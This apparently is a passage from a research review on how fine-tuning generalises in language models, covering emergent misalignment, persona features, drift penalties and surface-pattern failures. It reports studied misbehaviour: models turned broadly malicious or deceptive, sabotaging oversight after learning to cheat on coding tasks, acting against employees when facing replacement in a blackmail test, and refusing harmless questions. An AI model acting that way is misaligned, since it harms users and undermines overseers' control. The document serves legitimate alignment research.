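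Research on bad answers suggests that this difference matters. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on harmful answers and varied the subject and the task, such as tutoring or giving a critique. Misbehaviour spread easily to new subjects when the task stayed the same, and much less when the task changed. If good behaviour spreads the same way, Del Pinal and colleagues and the Harvard project tested the easier kind of transfer. OpenAI's coding result would then be more impressive, if it holds up.

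No independent group seems to have published a replication of the health-only result or a failure to replicate it. Outside groups would find it hard to repeat the experiment exactly, because the standard RL data and many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI. A looser replication on an open model would be more practical, and could include the missing test of one trait in one domain. OpenAI also reports, without giving figures, that its models with a lot of health data do especially well on alignment tests. That fits the result, but such models may differ from others in many ways.

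In the closest negative result, also from OpenAI, training on documents about well-behaved AIs made little consistent difference in chat and agent tests. The model read stories about good behaviour but received no reward for behaving well itself, so this isn't a failed replication. The two studies also used different models and amounts of data. Still, the contrast fits the generic-helpfulness control, in which exposure to the right subject matter did not help without the right reward.

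Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating a single trait. They trained four open models on one value at a time, using either DPO or SFT, and measured the effect on other values. The training reliably strengthened the intended value, but its effects on the others were hard to predict from the values' descriptions, so two values that sound alike won't necessarily improve together. They also cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

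Good behaviour learned in one setting sometimes spreads to settings where it is wrong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were all appropriate in their original setting, then tested them in related settings that called for different behaviour. In the tests on gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model.

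## What do experiments with bad answers reveal about transfer?

Transfer is easier to see with bad answers than with good ones because most models already behave fairly well. In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad answers in one domain makes it behave badly in others, and researchers can study how far this spreads and why. People who curate good answers hope that good behavior will spread in the same way, though the two effects may not be equally strong.

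### Insecure code and its controls

The first of these experiments appeared in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe it, along with later work, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no comment. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the machine change the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

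They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A model judge scored how harmful each answer was, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

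Three control datasets helped to show what caused this:

- Secure code. The answers to similar requests contained no security holes.
- Harmful requests. The model learned to comply with requests it would normally refuse.
- Insecure code on request. The answers were the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on security.

None of these had a similar effect. The last control is the most informative because it changes only the question. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent an answer seems to reveal. Slipping a security hole into a stranger's program seems malicious in a way that writing one for a class doesn't.

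This control may not work on smaller models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on both versions of the insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time with the plain version and 4.5% to 8.0% with the teaching version, so the teaching version was, if anything, worse. In the first training step, however, the plain version pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more, as expected. The evidence that intent matters therefore comes mostly from larger models.

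### From code to bad advice

Turner, Soligo and colleagues next built three datasets of bad advice on medicine, finance and extreme sports. One example is advice to a kayaker that a helmet and life jacket "aren't strictly necessary" in whitewater. Betley and colleagues report that models trained on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and that the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

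OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extended this to eight advice domains, including law, careers and car maintenance. For each domain, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than training on the obviously wrong ones. Removing only the obvious errors from a dataset would therefore leave in some of the most harmful examples.

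The training domain makes some difference. On 168 prompts outside the training subjects, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after medical training, 27.3% after sports and 34.5% after finance.

A single misalignment rate can hide much larger differences in how models misbehave. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models trained on insecure code or wrong maths answers gave no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, but the insecure-code models stereotyped people more often and the maths models became more deceptive. The starting model mattered more than the dataset. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible change, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for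 another, with no clear relation to model size.

Examples within one dataset also differ in how much harm they do. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, after which 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence by checking whether its training update pointed in the same direction as an update that would make misaligned answers more likely. Retraining without the most influential fifth of the examples lowered the rate to about 40%, while retraining without the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Training on a random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set.

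The most influential examples differed from model to model, and a standard classifier of harmful text was less effective at identifying them. If good answers work the same way, a small part of a curated set may produce most of the effect, and curators may not be able to recognise that part by reading it.

### The persona explanation

Why would bad car advice make a model praise violence? *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* looks for the answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Their method had three steps:

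1. Run GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after training on bad answers, and measure the change in each of 2.1 million features.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Add each of these features to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misbehaviour, and subtract it from the badly trained models to see whether the misbehaviour stops.

Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responds to text by morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the models trained on bad answers. Several others respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

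The researchers' explanation starts from pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many characters, some of them reckless or cruel. Making such a character more active raises the probability of the bad car advice, which lowers the training loss. But the character also has a typical way of talking about husbands and world domination, so those answers change as well. (The persona selection hypothesis extends this idea to post-training in general.)

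Reinforcement learning produced the same effect. When OpenAI rewarded its o3-mini model for wrong answers, the model became broadly misaligned and sometimes described itself in its reasoning as a "bad boy". A reward is only a number, so the model couldn't have copied the broader bad behaviour from someone else's answers. The researchers conclude that training probably drew on something the model had already learned.

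Nadaf tested this by looking for the persona in a model not yet trained on bad answers. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The response was identical, so any difference in its activations came from the description of the speaker. These differences were similar in four unrelated domains. Removing the shared part from the activations throughout training on bad answers cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same dimension had almost no effect. Adding the shared part to a model not trained on bad answers produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

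That is strong evidence that the broad effect depends on something already in this model. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment didn't distinguish a general bad character from the ability to give bad advice.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that no single evil persona can explain the results. They compared the directions in which different bad datasets had shifted one model's activations. The directions for medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%.

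The two accounts are easier to reconcile if a model has learned several bad characters. OpenAI also found that models trained on insecure code talked more about control and violating privacy, while those trained on bad advice tended to give harmful advice. Nadaf found that code shared the same persona structure as the other domains, but that result came from prompts describing a reckless speaker, not from a model trained on insecure code.

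### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical answers could learn at least two lessons from them. It could learn to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise, or to give bad advice about everything. Since the training contains only medical questions, one might expect the two to be equally likely.

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, presented at ICLR in 2026, compares models that learned the general lesson with models that learned the narrow one. Those that learned the general lesson reached a lower loss and were more stable when the researchers perturbed them. The general lesson also had more influence on a model's predictions for text like its pretraining data. In a survey registered before the results were known, experts failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects.

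A plausible reason is that to give bad answers only about medicine, the model must learn both the bad behaviour and a condition that turns it off on other topics. Nothing in the medical data rewards it for learning that condition. If the model already has a compact representation of "bad adviser", making it more active everywhere is a smaller change than learning both.

A drift penalty can make the model learn the narrow lesson instead. The developer adds a second term to the SFT loss:

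$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim O}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical answers. In the second, $O$ is a set of prompts about other subjects, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this movement.

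Suppose, to simplify, that answers to a non-medical question are either good or bad. The original model gives a bad answer with probability 0.01. A model that has learned the general lesson gives a bad answer with probability 0.20, so its divergence from the original is $0.20\log(0.20/0.01)+0.80\log(0.80/0.99)$, or about 0.43. A model that has learned the narrow lesson answers this question as before, so its divergence is zero. With a large enough $\beta$, the narrow lesson has the lower total loss, even though the general one fits the medical answers better.

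This penalty lets the model change freely on medical questions and applies only to changes elsewhere, whereas the drift penalties in DPO and GRPO restrain the model on its training questions. Researchers call the broader goal selective generalisation, which means letting the useful effects of some training data spread while blocking the harmful ones.

A developer could instead mix good answers on other subjects into the training data. But SFT on a good answer only raises the probability of the words in that answer, while the penalty compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token. The penalty therefore holds the model closer to its old behaviour on each prompt. Paulo and colleagues cite tests by Kaczér and colleagues of several safeguards, including a drift penalty and added safe data. None of the safeguards fully preserved the narrow lesson while preventing the broad one.

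The penalty would also limit the transfer of good behaviour. If a developer trains a model on careful health answers and holds its behaviour fixed on everything else, the model cannot become more careful in its answers about firmware.

### Is this really broad transfer?

Critics object that much of this transfer is between similar tasks. Bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are both written in ordinary English in reply to someone who wants to know what to do. They argue that the bad-advice datasets produced stronger results than insecure code because the training was more similar to the test. Insecure code is less similar to the test, but the result for it is weaker than it first appears. Nadaf notes that the 20% rate came from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct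 Mechanism* (2026) reports that in two families of open models, insecure code caused the effect only in versions specialised for coding.

Defenders reply that a domain is a subject, and that going from a wrong answer about vitamins to an answer about murdering a husband is a big change of subject. Some tests now exclude answers on the training subject. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* counts a misaligned answer only if it falls outside that subject, because a model trained on risky financial advice may well give a risky answer about making "a quick buck". Domingues and colleagues are stricter, dropping every test question on a subject that appears in even one training example. Training on bad answers still made the models substantially worse on the remaining questions, on average.

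Overlap in format may also matter, as well as overlap in subject. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the format of training data but not its content. For example, they turned a wrong answer about who can donate blood into a function that returns the same answer. These format changes cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code misbehaved more when they had to answer ordinary questions in the form of code.

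The critics are therefore right that format matters a great deal, but about half the effect remained when the format changed. In an OpenAI example, models trained to cheat on real programming tasks failed in a different way. They didn't become broadly malicious, but they deceived more and were more likely to sabotage oversight. What models learn from bad answers seems to transfer easily across subjects but less easily across formats. Misalignment can also persist only on prompts that resemble the training data, so a low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions doesn't rule it out.

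### How much of this applies to good answers?

If training favours general lessons because they are simpler than narrow ones, good answers should also have effects beyond their own domain. For example, becoming more careful everywhere might be simpler to learn than becoming careful only about antidepressants. But good and bad training differ in several ways that could weaken the effect, and researchers have tested some of them.

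The most obvious difference is how much room the model has to change. Domingues and colleagues' experiments are a useful test because, for 12 of their 13 bad datasets, they also trained models on good answers to the same questions. For the other, insecure code, they used secure code written for mostly different requests. The table shows six of their eight kinds of misbehaviour. A positive shift is how much worse the model got, as a share of how much worse it could have got, and a negative shift means it improved.

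| Behaviour | Average rate before training | Shift after bad answers | Shift after good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 54% | +0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 29% | +0.254 | +0.029 |
| Sycophancy | 23% | +0.127 | 0.000 |
| Discrimination | 9% | +0.236 | −0.007 |
| Dangerous content | 6% | +0.175 | −0.016 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.1% | +0.232 | +0.002 |

A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain why good answers improved the models so little. Good answers could hardly have reduced hostility to humans, which was almost absent to begin with. But the models started near the middle of the scale for deception, and good answers lowered the rate by only about 5 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the possible decrease. Bad answers raised it by about 21 points, over two-fifths of the possible increase. Hallucination and sycophancy also had room to improve, but good answers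 didn't reduce either.

How unlikely the model was to write an answer before training may explain more. A well-behaved model would have written many of the good answers anyway, so SFT on them changes it little. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky and safe answers to the same financial questions. The gradients, which determine the size of each update, were smaller for the safe answers. But the original safe answers were also much longer, which may have affected the gradients. When length was controlled for, the safe answers repaired the model much more slowly than they had first appeared to.

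The persona explanation also predicts that a bad answer can change a model more than a good one. Suppose a model treats its training answers as evidence about what kind of adviser it is imitating, and starts with a 99% probability that the adviser is careful and 1% that the adviser is reckless. A careful adviser gives a bad answer 1% of the time, and a reckless one half the time. One bad answer raises the probability of a reckless adviser from 1% to 34%, while one good answer raises the probability of a careful adviser only from 99% to 99.5%. Real training doesn't follow this calculation, but the example illustrates how a bad answer can carry much more information.

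Mixed datasets give some support for this. OpenAI kept the total at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. For health advice, 25% bad answers were enough to cause some misalignment, while code took 75%. In both domains, the toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad data, a level at which the tests found no misaligned answers.

OpenAI also tested whether the starting model's safety training matters, using versions of its models that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. These versions became about as misaligned as the ordinary ones with SFT, but substantially more misaligned with reinforcement learning (RL). A safer model produces less bad behaviour for RL to reward. This suggests that RL on good answers will work best when the model already behaves well at least some of the time.

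Training on bad answers can cause misbehaviour in other domains even in a model that has had no safety training. Betley and colleagues found this effect in a model that had previously only been pretrained, and it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version. They caution that insecure code was hard to separate from broader misbehaviour in this test.

These results make it more plausible that good answers can change something shared across subjects, but they don't show that ordinary good answers will. Domingues and colleagues trained on correct answers to fairly ordinary questions and found little effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues used deliberately difficult health conversations, so the training had more to correct. That may be why they saw gains on tests far from health, but the two studies also differ in their models, training methods and amounts of data.

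A fairer comparison would start with questions that a model answers well about half the time. Researchers could then train one copy on good answers and another on bad ones, choosing answers to which the original model assigns equally low probability. None of these studies did this. If the effect of training on bad answers still spread further, neither the model's room to improve or get worse nor the unlikelihood of the answers could explain the difference.

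## Do models learn a rule, a character or a surface pattern?

According to the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, a model learns a character from its training answers. A model that improves after training on good answers may instead have learned a rule, or a surface pattern that happened to fit the training questions.

A model that has learned a rule should apply it wherever the rule's conditions hold. If the model has learned a character, that character should also affect its behavior in situations that no rule covers. If it has learned a surface pattern, the behavior should appear only when the prompt has some feature, such as a particular format.

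### Which rule do the examples teach?

Suppose a developer wants a model to value affordability, but has only conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These choices fit a general preference for affordable things and a general preference for American things equally well. They also fit a preference that applies only to cheese.

More examples of the same kind won't settle the matter. Call the affordability explanation $A$, the American one $B$ and the cheese choices $D$. By Bayes' rule,

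$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both explanations predict every choice equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1, and ten thousand examples leave the odds unchanged. The developer could separate these two explanations by adding a case where the two values conflict, such as a choice between an expensive cheese from Vermont and a cheap one from Denmark. But for a realistic standard of good behaviour, many other explanations would fit the same examples, and the developer won't think of them all.

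In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues in effect changed which explanation of the fine-tuning data a model was likely to favor before it saw that data. They wrote two versions of a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. Both contained the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by affordability and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B, a pretrained model, on synthetic documents about each version, then fine-tuned both copies on identical cheese conversations.

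The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The other copy endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly, so the conversations had some effect even though they were consistent with both values. They may have served as evidence that the assistant acts on the values in the documents.

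So a good answer can help teach a model a lesson that the answer doesn't contain. It's less clear whether the model learns a rule, such as "choose the affordable option", or a character, such as an assistant that cares about affordability, because both predict the same choices here.

Li and colleagues also used scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test, in which an agent that may be replaced has a chance to leak data or endanger an employee. This time the spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning conversation was a chat with one question and one answer.

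With both the documents and the fine-tuning, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on answers that included written reasoning as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The documents alone also fell well short of the combined result.

The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed for a given result, by a factor of about 40 in one model and 60 in the other when the answers contained no reasoning. These factors exclude the documents themselves, which came to 41 million tokens. With enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero without the documents. The documents may therefore be most useful to developers who have few good answers.

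### Rules, reasons and one very general principle

If a model learns rules, a developer might get better results by writing more of them. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third split them into many subrules and was about as long as the second.

Adding subrules and adding reasons both reduced harmful behaviour. Reasons had the clearest advantage in reducing what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. A model can evidently learn the wording of a rule without learning its purpose.

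Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tried replacing specific rules with a single principle, to do what's best for humanity. They did this in the stage of Constitutional AI that trains a preference model. Their specific principles targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The general version used nine wordings of the single principle.

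One comparison used the same questions and pairs of answers and changed only the principles. The general principle did almost as well on some traits. It was much weaker on an AI's insistence on its own identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to human welfare.

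The general principle worked against these traits only in the largest model tested, which had 175 billion parameters, although smaller models could use it to recognise more ordinary harm. When the principle was applied to a wider range of questions, the largest preference model recognised ordinary harm even better than one trained on human feedback about helpfulness and harmlessness.

The researchers then used the preference models as rewards for reinforcement learning. An assistant trained on a principle about the good of humanity and on human judgements of helpfulness was nearly as harmless as one trained on principles about specific harms. Without the helpfulness judgements, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps.

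Kundu and colleagues warn that a principle as broad as "best for humanity" leaves its interpretation to the model, which must get it from pretraining. The phrase is compatible with many standards of conduct, and a developer who writes only those words doesn't know which one the model will apply.

### What kind of character would give this answer?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training brings out and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model learned to simulate in pretraining. They predict what a training answer will teach by asking what sort of character would give it.

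Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) confidential. If a user asks what the prompt contains, the model could answer "I don't know" or "I can't say". A curator who checks only for confidentiality would accept either answer. But "I don't know" is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

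Several results fit this picture. In one, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. In another, training on archaic names for birds led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Neither behaviour looks like a rule the model could have copied from the answers.

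Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a *user* flips a coin to decide whether the assistant will solve a probability problem (heads) or plan how to poison a city's water (tails). Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model behind it usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The result supports the persona model in that the Assistant's preferences extended well beyond the conversations that taught them. It is harder for the persona model to explain why those preferences affected the user's message, where the Assistant wasn't supposed to be speaking.

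Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. One alternative they consider is a "router", a simple mechanism that post-training adds to choose which character the model plays. A model with a router could play a consistent character within each conversation and still switch characters between conversations for superficial reasons.

### Four ethical characters from the same requests

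Del Pinal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests on four different ethical grounds. Refusals alone can't show whether the models also took on different characters, because all four constitutions call for refusing. The researchers therefore asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements of belief, such as "I have a duty to uphold justice and honesty in my actions". For roughly half the statements in each group, the answer that fits the ethical outlook is to disagree, so a model couldn't score high by agreeing with everything.

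The table gives the percentage of answers that supported each outlook. All the trained models in it are the harassment-only versions.

| Outlook tested | Before safety training | Consequences constitution | Duties constitution | Virtues constitution | Subordinate constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 61 | 84 | 35 | 47 | 60 |
| Duties | 63 | 32 | 96 | 65 | 79 |
| Virtues | 93 | 76 | 89 | 95 | 89 |
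| Deference to authority | 57 | 38 | 53 | 47 | 68 |

The consequentialist and duty-based models had trained on the same requests and had mostly refused them, but their answers to opinion questions unrelated to harassment moved in opposite directions and ended up conflicting. Neither a rule against helping with harassment nor a general "good assistant" character can explain that. The virtue-based model is less informative because the starting model already supported 93% of the virtue statements.

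The subordinate model's profile is the least clear. Its support for deference rose by about 12 points, but this was a change on only seven of the 60 statements about deference. Its support for duty rose more, by 16 points. Another subordinate model, trained on a broad range of harmful requests, supported deference in only 33% of its answers, openly rejected it in 5%, and hedged in the rest. It also hedged a lot about the other outlooks.

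Kundu and colleagues had run into a similar problem with statements from the same source. Their good-for-humanity assistants answered "no" to nearly everything, including a statement about welcoming immigrants, because they declined to express any opinion. Hedging may be in character for the subordinate model, since its constitution leaves ultimate goals to humans. If so, asking the model for opinions will tend to miss that character.

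The clear profiles could also come from the models picking up vocabulary. The duty constitution refers to the "inviolable moral standing" of persons, and the duty-based model, when asked about obeying superiors, brought up "inviolable moral duties and constraints". A model that had learned such phrases and continued in a way that fitted them could score much like one with a settled ethical outlook. A better test would use dilemmas where duty and consequences call for different actions, and score only what the model does.

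### Is there a single trait behind good behaviour?

If one trait were responsible for most good behaviour, models that did well on one alignment test would usually do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. They calculated Spearman's $\rho$ for every pair of evaluations. It is 1 if both rank the models in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

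The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107. When the researchers randomly shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. So the evaluations are related, but on average only weakly. Some evaluations can still be strongly correlated when the average is this low, and the researchers found clusters of related ones. But even two tests of reward hacking weren't strongly correlated.

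They also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the 33 scores that captures the most variation between models. It accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with between 15.3% and 20.8% for the shuffled scores. With only 13 models, some combination will always fit fairly well by chance. In a stricter check, the researchers left out one evaluation at a time and used the component from the rest to predict how the models would rank on it. The average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288.

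Several partly related traits would explain these figures better than either a single trait that determines most scores or a separate problem behind each alignment failure. The first component accounts for less than 30% of the variance, which is evidence against a single trait, although some of the remaining variance is probably noise.

General ability explains part of the pattern. After the researchers adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063, still more than chance would produce. The first component's share of the variance hardly changed.

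The models' shared history is harder to rule out as an explanation. All 13 came from OpenAI, over several generations. If the company reduced both sycophancy and deception in the same release, using separate training data for each, the two scores would improve together even without a common trait inside the model. The health-only experiment is better evidence of a shared cause, because the researchers changed one part of the training and measured what else changed.

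### When the model learns the formatting

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that this is incorrect and the correct answer is 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures like this to how developers assemble their data. Post-training combines many datasets, or chunks, each meant to teach a behaviour such as writing code or correcting a user's mistakes. Each chunk also contains accidental patterns. If the coding questions happen to use formal language, the model may learn that formal language should be answered with code.

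Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find such failures. It generates questions from combinations of features, has a model judge score the answers for a chosen fault, and then focuses on the features that produced the worst answers. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as an amusing riddle. SURF found misplaced behaviour in every model they tested. Because it searches for failures, its results don't show how often ordinary users encounter them.

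Tracing a failure to its cause requires the training data, which most companies don't publish. Murray and colleagues therefore used Tülu 3, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released all of it. Their second tool, TURF, works like this:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every training question and ten of every answer. TURF groups similar descriptions of questions together.
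2. For an answer that went wrong, a model picks out the features responsible, such as "provides extensive code examples".
3. TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that are closest to each of those features.
4. It counts which features the corresponding training questions share. The most common one that also appears in the failed question is the suspected trigger.

For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from questions with formal and elaborate vocabulary. The table gives this case and four others. Murray and colleagues found the iPhone pattern with a simple keyword search.

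| Cue in the question | What Tülu 3 does | Pattern in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Writes code that nobody requested | "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding collection |
| LaTeX, a format for typesetting mathematics | Writes code for a mathematics program it can't run, and invents the output | In one maths collection, 23% of questions use LaTeX and 65% of answers use the program |
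| "When did X invent Y?" | Denies true claims, for example that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod | About 250 examples correctly deny false claims in this form |
| Who made a particular AI model | Sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models | 220 examples teach the model about its own identity |
| The phrase "iPhone 13" | Refuses harmless questions about the phone | Several examples refuse to give technical details of it |

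Only 220 of the collection's 940,000 examples are identity examples. Small curated sets can strongly affect a model, as their advocates hope, but so can accidental patterns in those sets.

Some of these cues distort measurements of ability. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to maths problems without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 tried to use the unavailable program 50% more often, and its accuracy fell. Murray and colleagues also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of a data-extraction task from Tülu 3's training. The model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its performance dropped by 14%, while a model from another developer was barely affected.

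To test whether the pattern in the data caused the failure, the researchers retrained models on altered data. When the data had fewer examples that denied false inventions, the models denied fewer true ones. Adding examples that accepted true claims in the same form also helped. In every version, the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

The same remedy should apply to specialist answers. If every medical question in a collection receives a warning, the curators could add medical questions that don't need one and risky questions from other subjects that do. Then the subject no longer predicts the warning, and the model has to rely on the risk.

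Developers can't count on later training or a bigger model to remove these patterns. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some of them in Tülu 3 and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. The patterns appeared in all three sizes of the model, from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models but didn't eliminate them. A test without a system prompt may therefore overestimate the failures users will see in a product that has one.

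### One dataset can teach all of these

The invention questions belong to a collection of about 11,000 examples that teach a model to challenge false premises and be less sycophantic. When Murray and colleagues removed the rest of that collection, models also became less likely to deny true claims. The collection therefore seems to have made the models more contrary in general, as well as teaching them to associate denial with one form of question. The models could still apply the intended rule, although they may have learned part of it elsewhere.

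Del Pinal's harassment data may have had a similar mixture of effects. After training on it, models refused many requests about weapons, adopted different ethical positions and repeated phrases from their constitutions, so it would be a mistake to assume that a dataset like this teaches only one thing.

It can be hard to tell which kind of lesson explains a particular failure. Marks and colleagues discuss almost the same arithmetic mistake, in which Haiku 4.5 denies that 3+5=8. They suggest that the model has conflicting evidence about the Assistant, which appears knowledgeable but also answers "no" to simple sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions.

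The effect of wording on Haiku's answers is some evidence against the persona model. Murray and colleagues asked about one sum in several wordings, 20 times each. Haiku always answered "no" to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" It's hard to imagine a character who would treat these questions differently, but a learned surface cue could easily produce the difference. However, Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the mistake, and they didn't trace it to Claude's training data. Under the router idea, both explanations could be partly right, with a surface cue selecting the behaviour. But if any odd answer can be explained as a character played badly, the mistake isn't evidence for or against the persona model.

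The simplest way to detect a surface pattern is to reword a question without changing its meaning. Separating a rule from a character is harder, because a broad enough rule can produce the same behavior as a character. For example, training on Anthropic's difficult-advice data changed how a model behaved when it faced a dilemma itself. A rule about giving advice wouldn't explain that change, but a general rule against unethical shortcuts would.

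The system-prompt example suggests a cleaner experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model to answer "I don't know" and another to answer "I can't say", and confirm that both keep the secret equally well. They could then ask each copy about something unrelated, such as whether it ran a software test that it had skipped. If the first copy lies more often, a rule about confidentiality can't be the whole explanation. If it had learned a surface habit, it would say "I don't know" to ordinary questions that it can answer. If the two copies were equally honest, a prediction made in advance from the persona model would have failed.

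## How quickly does the effect fade with distance, and can that be predicted?

After training a model on health conversations, a developer can easily test its health answers. Testing every other domain takes a lot of work, and users will bring questions from domains that nobody thought to test. A formula that predicts the rate of some behaviour in other domains from its rate in the trained domain would help. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives such a formula for bad answers.

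### A line between two domains

The formula uses the probit transform, which turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The probit of a rate is the $z$ for which $\Phi(z)$ equals that rate, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates bunch up.

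Mukherjee and colleagues found that the transformed rates in two domains lie close to a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $p_{\text{trained}}$ is the share of answers in the trained domain that show the behaviour, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the same share in a domain outside the training data. Each pair of domains has its own intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$.

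As an invented example, suppose that $\alpha=-0.5$ and $\beta=0.6$ for a model trained on bad medical advice and tested on home repairs.

| Bad answers in medicine | Probit | $-0.5+0.6\times$ probit | Predicted bad answers in home repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | −1.1 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
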